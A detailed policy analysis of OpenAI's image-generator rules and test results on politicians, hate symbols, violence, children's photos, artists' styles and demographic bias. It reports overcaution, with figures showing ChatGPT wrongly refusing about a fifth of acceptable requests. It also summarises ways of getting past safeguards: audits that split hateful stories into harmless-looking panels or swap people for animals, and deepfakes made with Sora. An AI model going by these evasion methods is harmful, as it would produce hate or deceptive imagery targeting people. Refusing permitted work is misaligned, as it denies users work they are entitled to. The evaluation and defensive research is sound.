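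### Outside tests

In April 2025, reporters at CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, got ChatGPT to produce damaging images of politicians despite the rules. Such a test can show that the safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, ran a broader comparison for CJR in October 2025. It asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology leaders, at a protest. ChatGPT's 4o image generator allowed images of about half of them, including Vance, Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.

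That put ChatGPT in the middle. Grok allowed all fifteen and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, although neither produced an accurate likeness of Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest until that October, when it began to allow realistic images of figures such as Trump and Swift. Sora was the most restrictive and produced videos of people only if the tester tagged their cameo. But Reality Defender, a company that detects AI fakes, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes with Sora within a day of the app's release.

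A picture of Harris at a protest doesn't obviously break any of the rules in the addendum, so ChatGPT's 50% result isn't necessarily a failure rate. If anything, the refusals are harder to explain. The people ChatGPT refused to draw may have opted out, or the filters may have treated a protest as too sensitive for some politicians and not for others. The chat model may also have been inconsistent, which is hard to rule out because CJR doesn't give the number of attempts for each person. A test of fifteen people in one kind of scene is too small to separate these explanations, but it does show that the old block was gone and that something was still stopping many requests.

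Neither test can measure how many misleading images people made. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) reviewed incidents, experiments and company documents up to 1 October 2026 and concluded that public reporting can't measure how common misuse of current generators is. It mentions synthetic group portraits, which Reuters debunked, linking Mamdani and other public figures to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. But such fact-checks usually don't identify the generator, and the paper names one only where its source confirms it.

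### The 2025 Canadian election

Canada voted on 28 April 2025, a month after OpenAI changed its rules. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2026), Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. On X they searched for election-related words such as the party leaders' names, and left out retweets and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. They then ran every image through a neural-network detector they had trained on more than five million real and synthetic images.

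The detector flagged 11,005 images, or 5.86%. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. Livernoche and colleagues call all of these deepfakes, which is misleading because their detector is meant to flag AI-generated images of any kind. Many of the images they classed as non-political were simple logo edits or overlays, so the 5.86% is not the share of images that showed a fake politician.

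The detector also makes mistakes, which Livernoche and colleagues measured on 1,220 images checked by hand. It was right about 99.2% of the real ones and 77.9% of the fakes. If π is the true share of synthetic images, the share it flags should be 77.9% of the fakes plus 0.8% of the real images:

0.0586 = 0.779π + 0.008(1 − π)

This gives π ≈ 0.066, so the true share was probably nearer 6.6%. The detector would have missed some 2,700 synthetic images and wrongly flagged about 1,400 real ones, so the overall figure is slightly too low, as Livernoche and colleagues say. On Bluesky, though, where synthetic images were rarer, more than a third of the flagged images could be false alarms. These corrections are rough because the 0.8% false-positive rate comes from eight or nine errors on 1,057 real images.

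The researchers used another AI model to assign each post with a flagged image to one of seven categories, based on the image and its text. The abstract describes most of the deepfakes as benign or non-political, but those two categories total 49.4% in the results. "Benign" includes political satire and symbolic images. The other five categories are defamatory, conspiratorial, propaganda, fabricated (imitating realistic or news pictures) and hate.

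The flagged images made up 7.9% of the image posts on X but received only 0.5% of the views. Those that Livernoche and colleagues considered politically harmful accounted for 0.1% of all views. Fabricated images were less common than most other political categories but got more views. Allowing realistic pictures of politicians bears most directly on this kind of image.

The study's detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't identify which generator made an image. The training generators named in the paper include DALL·E, Imagen and Flux but not 4o image generation, so it isn't clear how well the detector would have recognised ChatGPT's new pictures. The study also doesn't include a comparison with the weeks before 25 March. The results are mildly reassuring about AI images in that election as a whole, but they can't show whether OpenAI's new rule made things better or worse.

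### Political images in later versions

OpenAI gave no results for political images in its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0. The Images 2.5 card has a "Political" category, with results for both models on the same hostile prompts.

| Version | Harmless image | Forbidden image blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
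| Images 2.5 Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |

Sunburst's failure rate is a third of Images 2.0's, but the percentages match what 282 prompts would give with three failures for Images 2.0, one for Sunburst and two for Flare. In the best case for Sunburst, Images 2.0 also failed the one prompt that Sunburst failed, so Images 2.0 alone failed the other two. McNemar's test then gives p = 2 × 1/2² = 0.5, which is no evidence of an improvement.

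The low rates are still encouraging, whichever version is best. But they don't quite measure how well the versions handle public figures, because OpenAI did not define "Political" and put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category called "Other". The fake picture of a minister taking a bribe could belong in either category. "Other" also covers religious figures, religious satire and attempts to jailbreak the system. Forbidden images got through on 2.08% of the prompts in "Other" with Images 2.0, 1.64% with Sunburst and 1.53% with Flare. OpenAI also did not report how often these versions refuse legitimate satire, or whether they respect the opt-out list.

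### The rule now

In the addendum, OpenAI presented political images mainly as a benefit, under "political speech". By 2026, its tone had changed. In the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI listed convincing political deepfakes of real people among the dangers of greater realism and wrote that they violate its usage policies.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule applies to everyone, famous or not, and depends on whether people could mistake the result for the real thing. An obvious caricature of a president needs no consent, but a realistic image of an event that never happened may well need it. This seems a better test than fame, and it covers the deception missing from the addendum's list.

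The policies also forbid defamation, impersonation, election interference and political campaigning. So a campaign worker who uses ChatGPT to draw an opponent as a clown appears to break the rules, even if nobody could mistake the picture for a photograph. A voter with no part in a campaign would probably be allowed to make the same picture.

But these rules cover what users do with images and don't determine what the generator will draw. In a guide for people learning to use the tool, OpenAI advises users who generate images of real people to make sure they have permission to use the likeness, though ChatGPT has no obvious way to check that they do.

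## Hateful symbols, violence and requests once refused as offensive

OpenAI's new rule on public figures mostly concerns who is in a picture, while its new rules on hateful symbols and violence depend on the picture's purpose, which is harder for a filter to detect.

### What changed

According to the 2023 DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI removed images of some hate symbols from the training data, along with graphic sexual and violent content. It also relied on blocklists, refusals and classifiers, as it did for public figures. A blocklist can't distinguish a request for a museum poster from one for a recruitment poster if both contain the word "swastika".

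In the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI allowed hateful symbols in a "critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as the image didn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. It still tried to block extremist propaganda and recruitment material. Under this policy, ChatGPT could draw a 1930s Berlin street with swastika banners for a history lesson, but it should refuse to draw a poster urging people to join a neo-Nazi group.

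What the policy allows depends largely on the words "clearly" and "neutral". A flattering portrait of an SS officer may contain no slogan, and whether it praises Nazism is a matter of interpretation. The word "clearly" seems to mean that such doubtful cases are allowed. "Neutral" is an odder test, because a plain swastika on a white background is arguably the most neutral picture of one and also the easiest for an extremist to reuse.

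OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional settings, and named game development, history and education among the uses it wanted to support. It aimed to block photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts" but didn't specify which ones. This rule probably allows a painting of a gory medieval battle, but it is unclear whether it allows a photorealistic version. OpenAI still prohibited images that encourage self-harm or explain how to do it. It acknowledged that harmful gore is hard to distinguish from documentary violence, and said it was more permissive about such cases than it had been with DALL·E, except for users it believed to be under 18.

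The third change, which the addendum does not mention, affected edits that ChatGPT had treated as insulting, such as making a person in a picture heavier.

### The reasons for allowing more

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang acknowledged the painful history of symbols like the swastika, but argued that a complete ban could erase "meaningful conversations and intellectual exploration". She also mentioned cultural uses; the swastika is a religious symbol for many Hindus, Buddhists and Jains. OpenAI would instead keep working on technical ways to recognise and refuse harmful uses.

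Jang wrote that her team had asked itself whether its discomfort with "offensive" requests came from personal taste or a real prospect of harm. She blamed the old refusals on a lack of clear guidelines for the model.

There is some evidence that the old system refused too much. Cheng and colleagues, whose benchmark consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, found that DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT refused 34% of those about violence and 28% of those about discrimination. Through the API, the rates were 15% and 11%. But they also tested prompts that really were harmful, and there the stricter system had something to show for its caution:

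| Subject | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, ChatGPT | Harmful prompts refused, API | Harmful prompts refused, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 15% | 34% | 53.5% | 69% |
| Discrimination | 11% | 28% | 16% | 60% |

For violence, ChatGPT's additional checks raised refusals of harmless prompts by 19 points and refusals of harmful ones by only 15.5, which supports OpenAI's decision to relax. For discrimination, the checks raised refusals of harmless prompts by 17 points and refusals of harmful ones by 44. The ChatGPT figures come from only 100 machine-written prompts per subject, but a 44-point rise is too large to be sampling error. On these results, OpenAI had a better case for loosening its treatment of violence than its treatment of hate.

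### Harm that doesn't show in the request

A rule that depends on context works only if the system can identify the context. A user who wants a swastika banner for a history lesson and one who wants it for a propaganda leaflet may type the same words and receive the same image. Users can also falsely claim that an image is for a school project.

On bullying, OpenAI conceded that users might find ways to harass somebody that "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". For example, if a girl's classmates have nicknamed her Piggy, one of them can ask for a cartoon pig in the school's uniform and send it to her. Neither the request nor the picture is objectionable in itself, and no sensible rule would ban cartoon pigs. OpenAI said that people could report abuse through its help centre and that it would adjust its safeguards as new kinds of abuse emerged. This is a reasonable approach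 to such cases, though it helps the girl only after she has received the picture.

Requests to edit a photograph raise a separate concern, because the photograph usually shows a real person who could be the target. Jang was right that there is nothing offensive about being heavy or having Asian features. Somebody may want to see how they would look at another weight, or a costume designer may be planning a role. But a bully would also type "make this person heavier", and exaggerated eyes are common in anti-Asian caricature. The old refusals may have protected some people even though the reason for them, as Jang understood it, was bad.

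The person in the photograph might not have agreed to the edit, which would have been a better reason for caution. OpenAI's later consent rule addresses this only if users follow it.

### Test results for violence, abuse and hate

OpenAI reported results for violent, abusive and hateful imagery as a single category. The table shows them next to the results for erotic content, in the same layout as the overall scores.

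| Content | Source of examples | Number | Checks in use | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse | Unsafe | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Human testers | 1,266 | Filters only | 0.914 | 0.917 | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Human testers | 1,266 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.952 | 0.795 | 4.8% | 20.5% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Synthetic | 1,627 | Filters only | 0.959 | 0.889 | 4.1% | 11.1% |
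| Violent, abusive or hateful | Synthetic | 1,627 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.968 | 0.821 | 3.2% | 17.9% |
| Erotic | Human testers | 364 | Filters only | 0.971 | 0.912 | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Erotic | Human testers | 364 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.979 | 0.884 | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Erotic | Synthetic | 927 | Filters only | 0.990 | 0.875 | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Erotic | Synthetic | 927 | Filters and chat refusals | 0.992 | 0.859 | 0.8% | 14.1% |

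In the human testers' conversations, the filters alone failed about three times as often on violent, abusive and hateful imagery as on erotic imagery. With this many examples, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the rules themselves probably account for much of it. OpenAI tried to block nearly all erotic imagery, so a filter mainly has to detect it. With a swastika or a bloody corpse, the filter also has to distinguish a history lesson or a film still from a threat.

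The rates of wrongful refusal fit this explanation. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the rate from 8.3% to 20.5% for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, but only from 8.8% to 11.6% for erotic imagery. By the calculation used for the overall scores, the chat refusals would block 122 more legitimate requests for violent, abusive and hateful imagery and stop 38 more unsafe images, or about three legitimate requests blocked for each unsafe image stopped. The ratio for erotic imagery is similar, but the numbers are much smaller, at 28 legitimate requests and 8 unsafe images.

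ChatGPT still refused about a fifth of the acceptable requests in an area where OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules, the highest such rate among the three risk areas with published scores. Anyone who judged the release by its written rules would have overestimated how much freedom users got, at least with requests like the red teamers'. Perhaps the chat model's training still reflected the older, stricter policy.

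The filters appeared considerably more effective in the synthetic conversations, where 4.1% of results were unsafe, than in the human ones, where 8.6% were. OpenAI's remark that the two methods gave similar results is therefore not well supported in this category.

The addendum gives no separate score for hateful symbols, although they were the subject of the most conspicuous rule change in this category. The combined unsafe rate of 4.8% on 1,266 examples means about 61 failures, if OpenAI graded each example once. If 61 of the examples had been requests for extremist uses of swastikas, the system could have failed on every one of them and the published score would be the same. There is also no baseline from the older model, DALL·E 3, because the evaluations OpenAI listed in its card cover demographic bias, sexual imagery and public figures, but not hate or violence.

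### Hateful images without hateful symbols

Two audits from 2026 suggest that symbols may be a minor part of the problem. Overlapping teams centred on CISPA, a German information security research institute, tested later versions of OpenAI's generator. Developers use the models behind ChatGPT Images 1.5 and 2.0 under the names GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies picture stories in which each image looks ordinary and only the sequence is hateful. Its historical model is a Nazi children's book from 1936. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Together, the pictures can convey a hateful message without a swastika, and a filter that examines them separately would find little to flag.

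The researchers screened 4,151 posts from the message board 4chan and kept 55 that they could turn into such stories. Fifty targeted a social group, and the other five were cruel distortions of children's tales. They wrote each story as a series of two to five requests, in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, and ran every combination three times, for 990 attempts per model. When a safety check blocked a request, they sent the same request once more. Human annotators then judged each finished story as a whole.

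Of the 940 stories GPT Image 1.5 completed, 82.9% were hateful, as were 99.0% of the 929 that GPT Image 2 completed. These percentages exclude stories with a missing panel, some of which the safeguards had stopped. If all the incomplete stories are counted as harmless, the shares fall to about 79% and 93% of all attempts. Three Google models gave similar results, so the weakness isn't unique to OpenAI.

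In English, 99.0% of the older OpenAI model's completed stories were hateful, the same as GPT Image 2's overall figure. The older model's lower share in Chinese, 66.1%, doesn't show that it was safer, because it often garbled the Chinese writing in signs and speech bubbles and so lost the point of the story. GPT Image 2 can write Chinese properly. OpenAI had presented readable text as one of the main attractions of its new kind of generator, and here better text rendering made hateful stories easier to produce.

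The other audit, *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), tested hateful scenes with animals or toy characters in place of people. Propagandists have long used this device, for instance by drawing Jews as rats. The team took scenes from 4chan and from historical images on Wikimedia Commons, a free media archive, and replaced the people with cats, rabbits, foxes, pigs and a popular doll. It tried making the images from text alone, by editing a picture, and over two turns of conversation.

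GPT Image 2 was the most restrained of the models tested, producing an image for 66.6% of the text requests, while every other model did so for at least 96%. But annotators judged all of GPT Image 2's images from text to be hateful. It also returned a hateful image for 68.0% of the edit requests and 75.3% of the conversational ones, counting those it refused. It produced images for 55.8% of the English text requests and 77.3% of the Chinese ones, which suggests that its safeguards work less well in Chinese.

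These results support OpenAI's decision to drop a flat ban on symbols, since a ban would have stopped few of these images while blocking history lessons. But they also cast doubt on the policy that replaced it, because a rule based on context needs a checker that can assess context, and the checkers in these audits often failed to do so. OpenAI's public moderation tool, which is separate from ChatGPT's own safety stack, caught only 7.3% of the hateful stories that Leng and colleagues gave it. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of their detectors, recognised 73.9% of the hateful animal images.

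Both teams found ways to do better. A monitor that read every request in a conversation so far, not just the latest, caught 97.3% of the hateful stories and stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. For the animals, one AI model described the picture, another rewrote the description with human figures, and a final model judged it. This method caught 92.7% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless ones.

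These false-alarm rates are probably too optimistic for OpenAI's purposes, because the harmless examples were everyday scenes, such as a friendly park ranger in place of a hostile hunter. OpenAI said it wanted to allow images like an anti-racist comic or a lesson on Nazi propaganda. These would have been a much harder test, because they have to show the hateful idea to criticise it.

### Why OpenAI's own figure is so much lower

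OpenAI published only combined results for Images 2.0 at release. Its card for Images 2.5 splits up the addendum's broad category and includes Images 2.0 as a baseline. The table gives the share of hostile prompts that led to a forbidden image reaching the user. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts in each category, so the counts here are inferred from the percentages.

| Category | Likely number of prompts | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | Images 2.5 Flare |
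|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 555 | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 118 | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |

Each version probably failed on two of 555 hate prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of hostile requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 0.04% and 1.3%. Even the top of that range is far below the audits' figures for the same generation of model.

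The choice of prompts accounts for much of the gap. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images across all its categories, while *AnimalFarm* looked for hateful material that existing safeguards were likely to miss. If OpenAI had added 50 requests like those in *AnimalFarm* to its 555, and Images 2.0 had failed on 33 of them, the failure rate for hate would have been 35 out of 605, or 5.8%, sixteen times the published figure. These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users make hateful images.

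The tests also differ in what is judged. Leng and colleagues judged complete stories. If each image were judged separately, every panel of the same story could pass as harmless.

Definitions also differ. OpenAI counted violations of its own policy. Chu and colleagues used a definition of hate from Anthropic, another AI company, and Leng and colleagues included harmful stereotyping and humiliation. A demeaning stereotype with no slur or symbol might be hateful under Leng and colleagues' definition but allowed, or at least borderline, under OpenAI's policy.

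The most worrying possibility is that OpenAI's automated grader overlooked some hateful images. It recorded a harmless picture for 82.7% of the hate prompts with Images 2.0, and for 87.7% and 89.5% with the two newer models. If the grader missed coded hate as often as GPT-5.5 did in *AnimalFarm*, some of those pictures were hateful and the 0.36% figure is too low. OpenAI could easily check this by having people review a few hundred of them.

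Finally, the researchers sent their requests directly to the image models through the API. A ChatGPT user's request normally goes through a chat model first, and the DALL·E 3 results on discrimination show how much this step can affect the outcome. The same stories might fail more often in ChatGPT today, but neither audit tested this. OpenAI described its own test as covering the "end-to-end safety system" but did not specify whether the prompts went through ChatGPT or the API.

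## Minors and living artists: where OpenAI stayed cautious

OpenAI loosened its rules on politicians and swastikas in the addendum, but it banned all edits of realistic pictures of children and refused to imitate the styles of living artists.

### Photographs of children

Joanne Jang wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that whenever a decision involved younger users, her team "decided to play it safe". The strictest resulting rule barred users at launch from editing any uploaded image of a photorealistic child, whatever the edit was for. Users could still request a realistic picture of an invented child in text, provided the request obeyed the other rules. For example, a mother could ask for a realistic picture of a boy flying a kite, but she couldn't upload a photo of her son and ask ChatGPT to add a kite. OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow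 such edits later.

OpenAI backs this rule with several checks for child sexual abuse material. It compares every upload with known abuse images using Safer, a tool from Thorn, an American non-profit that builds child-protection software. Safer uses hash matching: it computes a digital fingerprint of an image and looks for it among the fingerprints of images that people have identified and verified. If OpenAI confirms a match, it rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting hub.

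Hash matching only recognises known images, so it can't catch newly generated ones. OpenAI therefore also runs uploads and generated images through Thorn's classifier, which estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. It uses a separate classifier to check for generated sexual content involving minors. These checks cover outside developers and business customers as well as ChatGPT users.

Scanning uploads also matters when users aren't asking for an image. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that some users had uploaded abuse images and either asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail or used them in sexual role-play.

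### How well the age check worked

To enforce the ban on editing uploads that show children, OpenAI adapted a classifier it already used in Sora to detect people under 18. The new version labels each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. If a picture contains both an adult and a child, the correct label is "child", so the ban covers most family photographs.

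OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images. Recall is the share of real cases it found, and precision is the share of its positive results that were correct. The last three columns are approximate values derived from the published figures.

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 | 2,013 | 20 | 211 |
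| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 713 | 206 | 178 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1,080 | 33 | 270 |

For children, a recall of 0.97 means the classifier found about 1,080 of the 1,113 images and missed about 33. Those 1,080 made up 80% of the images it labelled "child", so it must have applied that label to about 1,350 images, including about 270 that showed no photorealistic child.

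Most of those 270 were adults. The classifier failed to label 206 of the adults as adults, but it missed only about 20 photorealistic people of any age, so it must have labeled at least 186 of the 206 as "child". The remaining wrong flags were drawings or other unrealistic images. About one adult in five would have been unable to edit their own picture.

OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier might mistake younger-looking adults for children. It had deliberately tuned it to treat borderline cases as "child". A simple rule shows why this can make sense. Let p be the probability that an image shows a child, M the cost of missing a child and F the cost of wrongly blocking somebody else. Blocking is the better choice whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

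p > F / (F + M)

If failing to detect a child is 20 times as bad as mistaking an adult for one, the system should block any image with more than a 1 in 21 chance of showing a child. A classifier set that way will mistake many adults for children, but the difference in harm justifies those errors. OpenAI didn't publish its threshold or say how it weighed the two errors.

The balance seems defensible because a wrongly flagged adult loses only one editing feature, while a missed child may end up in a humiliating or sexual picture. The other filters still apply when the age check misses a child's photo, so the 33 misses would not necessarily leave children unprotected.

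 The other filters also still apply to a child's photo that the age check misses, so 33 misses do not mean 33 unprotected children.

False alarms probably made up a larger share of flagged images in practice than in the test, where more than a quarter of the images showed photorealistic children. If only 500 of 10,000 uploads showed them, and the classifier made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, it would catch 485 of the 500 and wrongly flag nearly 900 other images. About two thirds of the blocked uploads would then show no photorealistic child.

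The ban on editing photos of children probably inconvenienced users more than the classifier's mistakes did. Most people who upload a picture of a child want something harmless, like removing a stranger from the background of a holiday photo. OpenAI refused all edits to these photos because it wasn't yet confident that it could pick out the dangerous requests.

These results measure only how well the classifier recognises children. OpenAI published no figures on how often sexual images of minors got past its other checks, although it did for erotic content in general.

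### The edit ban and the 2026 abuse classifier

It is unclear whether OpenAI has lifted its ban on editing children's photographs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the Images 2.5 card both mention "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but neither says whether the ban still applies. Images 2.5 checks the picture and prompt together, which would suit a narrower rule because it could in principle allow the kite edit and refuse a sexual one.

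Neither card gives separate results for minors. The closest category in the Images 2.5 card is "Sexual". In that category, OpenAI found that forbidden images reached the user on 2.07% of hostile prompts with Images 2.0, 0.52% with Sunburst and 1.04% with Flare. Those percentages fit four, one and two failures on 193 prompts, too few failures to rank the versions.

OpenAI was much more forthcoming about a new classifier for abuse images, publishing a model card on 16 November 2026 with sections on training data, demographic performance and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier, which vetted organisations can use for free. The classifier also signals whether an abuse image may be AI-generated.

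According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive images. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be right (1 ÷ 0.52), which matters because human reviewers have to look at the flagged images. Early partners reported mixed but mostly encouraging results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

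The worst result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the test images are representative, the signal is about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

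Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers don't release model cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better. The 2025 addendum left the same gap in its reporting on the age check, because OpenAI gave no breakdown by race, sex or age of the 33 children the check missed.

When people look for abuse material, ChatGPT now also interrupts them with a warning and directions to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. OpenAI had launched a separate version of ChatGPT for ages 13 to 17 that August, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) notes.

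### The rule on artists' styles

The generator can imitate some artists' styles if a user names them in the prompt. OpenAI wrote that this had raised "important questions and concerns within the creative community" and that it was taking a conservative approach while it learned how artists used the tool. OpenAI therefore added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist.

OpenAI had already announced this refusal in the 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, along with a blocklist of living artists' names. With artists, then, OpenAI was cautious mainly in keeping an existing rule. It published no test of how often the refusal worked, and a user could try to avoid it by describing an artist's colours and brushwork without giving a name.

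The addendum does not address the styles of studios, and that gap became obvious within days. Users filled social media with photographs of themselves, their pets and famous news events redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbour Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait of himself his profile picture on X. The White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of an immigration officer arresting a weeping woman.

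An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT refused to copy the styles of individual living artists but could copy "broader studio styles". Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed its best-known films, is alive. On that reading, a user who was refused an image in Miyazaki's style could ask for Ghibli's instead, even if the resulting picture would be the same.

The distinction between a studio's style and a living artist's has some merit. Many people create the look of an animated film, and a ban on every studio's style would rule out a large part of popular visual culture. But the distinction works badly for Ghibli. Users who asked for "Ghibli" wanted the look of Miyazaki's films, not the loose lines and pale watercolour of *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya*, which Isao Takahata, another co-founder, made there. The distinction also protects an illustrator who works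 alone better than one whose drawings appear under a studio's name.

Artists objected strongly. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who had already sued other makers of image generators, called the trend exploitation and accused OpenAI of using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products. Many people also shared a 2016 clip in which Miyazaki called a computer-generated animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a grotesque crawling figure, not an imitation of his own work, so the remark is weaker evidence than it seems.

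Both of OpenAI's cautious rules applied when parents wanted a Ghibli version of a family photograph. The rule on living artists allowed the style because it made an exception for studios, but the ban on editing photographs of children should have blocked the upload.

The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention neither living artists nor studios. OpenAI may still apply the 2025 rule, but the cards don't confirm this or report what the company has learned from the creative community since.

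### Why these cases and not the others

OpenAI's rules on children are strict largely because the potential harm is severe. Sexual images of children are also a crime to possess in most places, which gave OpenAI strong legal reasons to be strict. But OpenAI banned even harmless, legal edits, such as adding a kite to a child's photo, because it didn't trust itself to separate them from harmful ones. It was willing to learn from mistakes after launch with hateful symbols, but not with children.

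Neither the law nor the severity of the harm explains OpenAI's caution about living artists well. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, although whether a company may train a model on those works without permission is a separate dispute. Imitating a living painter can take work away from that painter, but a convincing fake of a minister taking a bribe could do more damage, and the addendum has no specific rule against such fakes.

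OpenAI probably stayed cautious about living artists because it thought it would lose less by refusing to copy them than by refusing to draw public figures. It saw satire, history and political speech as good reasons to draw politicians, and it named no comparable benefit from copying a living artist. It also had to consider an organised group of critics, some of whom were already suing AI companies. The rule on artists is easy to state, since an artist is either alive or dead, but this is a less likely explanation because DALL·E's ban on public figures was easy to state too, and OpenAI dropped it.

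Oddly, a famous living painter had to opt out to stop ChatGPT from drawing her face, but OpenAI protected her style by default.

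## Demographic bias: the one area compared with the old model

The addendum's most detailed results are on demographic bias, the tendency to draw some kinds of people more than others when the user hasn't said whom to draw. OpenAI had announced no new rule on this subject, but seven of the fourteen tables cover it. Only those seven include DALL·E 3, which OpenAI left out of its safety scores. OpenAI concluded that the new generator was less biased than DALL·E 3 on every metric. Its figures mostly support this, though the improvement was much smaller for gender than for race.

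### How OpenAI measured bias

OpenAI used prompts that don't specify people's demographic traits. Some describe an individual, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others describe a group, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and used automated tools to sort the people in the images by gender (male or female), race (seven categories) and skin tone (four categories).

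The simplest results are the class shares, such as the percentage of people who look male. OpenAI warned that these are hard to interpret across many prompts and expected two other measures to be more useful. One is the share of prompts that produce more than one class in 20 tries. This standard is easy to meet, because 19 male doctors and one female doctor would be enough.

The other measure is Shannon entropy, which captures how evenly the images are spread over the classes. For k classes with shares p₁ to pₖ, it is:

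H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

H is 0 if every image falls into the same class and 1 if all classes are equally common. OpenAI didn't give the formula, but dividing by log₂ k is the usual way to get the maximum of 1 it described. OpenAI called this measure "skew", although a higher score means a less skewed result.

| Trait | Prompts | Largest class | Its share, DALL·E 3 | Its share, 4o | Mixed prompts, DALL·E 3 | Mixed prompts, 4o | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o |
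|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Individuals | Male | 86% | 79% | 35% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gender | Groups | Male | 61% | 56% | 95% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race | Individuals | White | 90% | 67% | 52% | 85% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Race | Groups | White | 81% | 64% | 80% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone | Individuals | Light | 90% | 59% | 61% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone | Groups | Light | 88% | 62% | 89% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

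All eighteen comparisons favour the new generator. OpenAI didn't say how many prompts it used, so it is hard to judge how much chance contributed to the smaller differences, but the changes in race and skin tone are large.

Not every demographic gained, however. In images of individuals, the share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%, while the share of East Asians fell from 7% to 2%. In images of groups, the share of East Asians fell from 13% to 4%. Southeast Asians stayed at 0% throughout, as did people with very dark skin.

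OpenAI didn't claim that any particular mix is correct. Its eventual goal was to fit such images to the user's location. That makes sense for race, since a user in Nairobi who asks for pictures of doctors probably doesn't expect two-thirds of them to be white. It works less well for gender, where OpenAI also wanted more balanced results. In a country where few doctors are women, matching reality there would mean drawing mostly men.

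### Why the gender entropy is so low

If we pool all the new generator's images of individuals, 79% show men and 21% show women. The entropy of that split is:

−(0.79 × log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 × log₂ 0.21) ≈ 0.27 + 0.47 = 0.74

OpenAI reported 0.27, most likely because it calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then took the average, and because most prompts lean heavily towards one gender. This is an inference, because OpenAI didn't explain the calculation.

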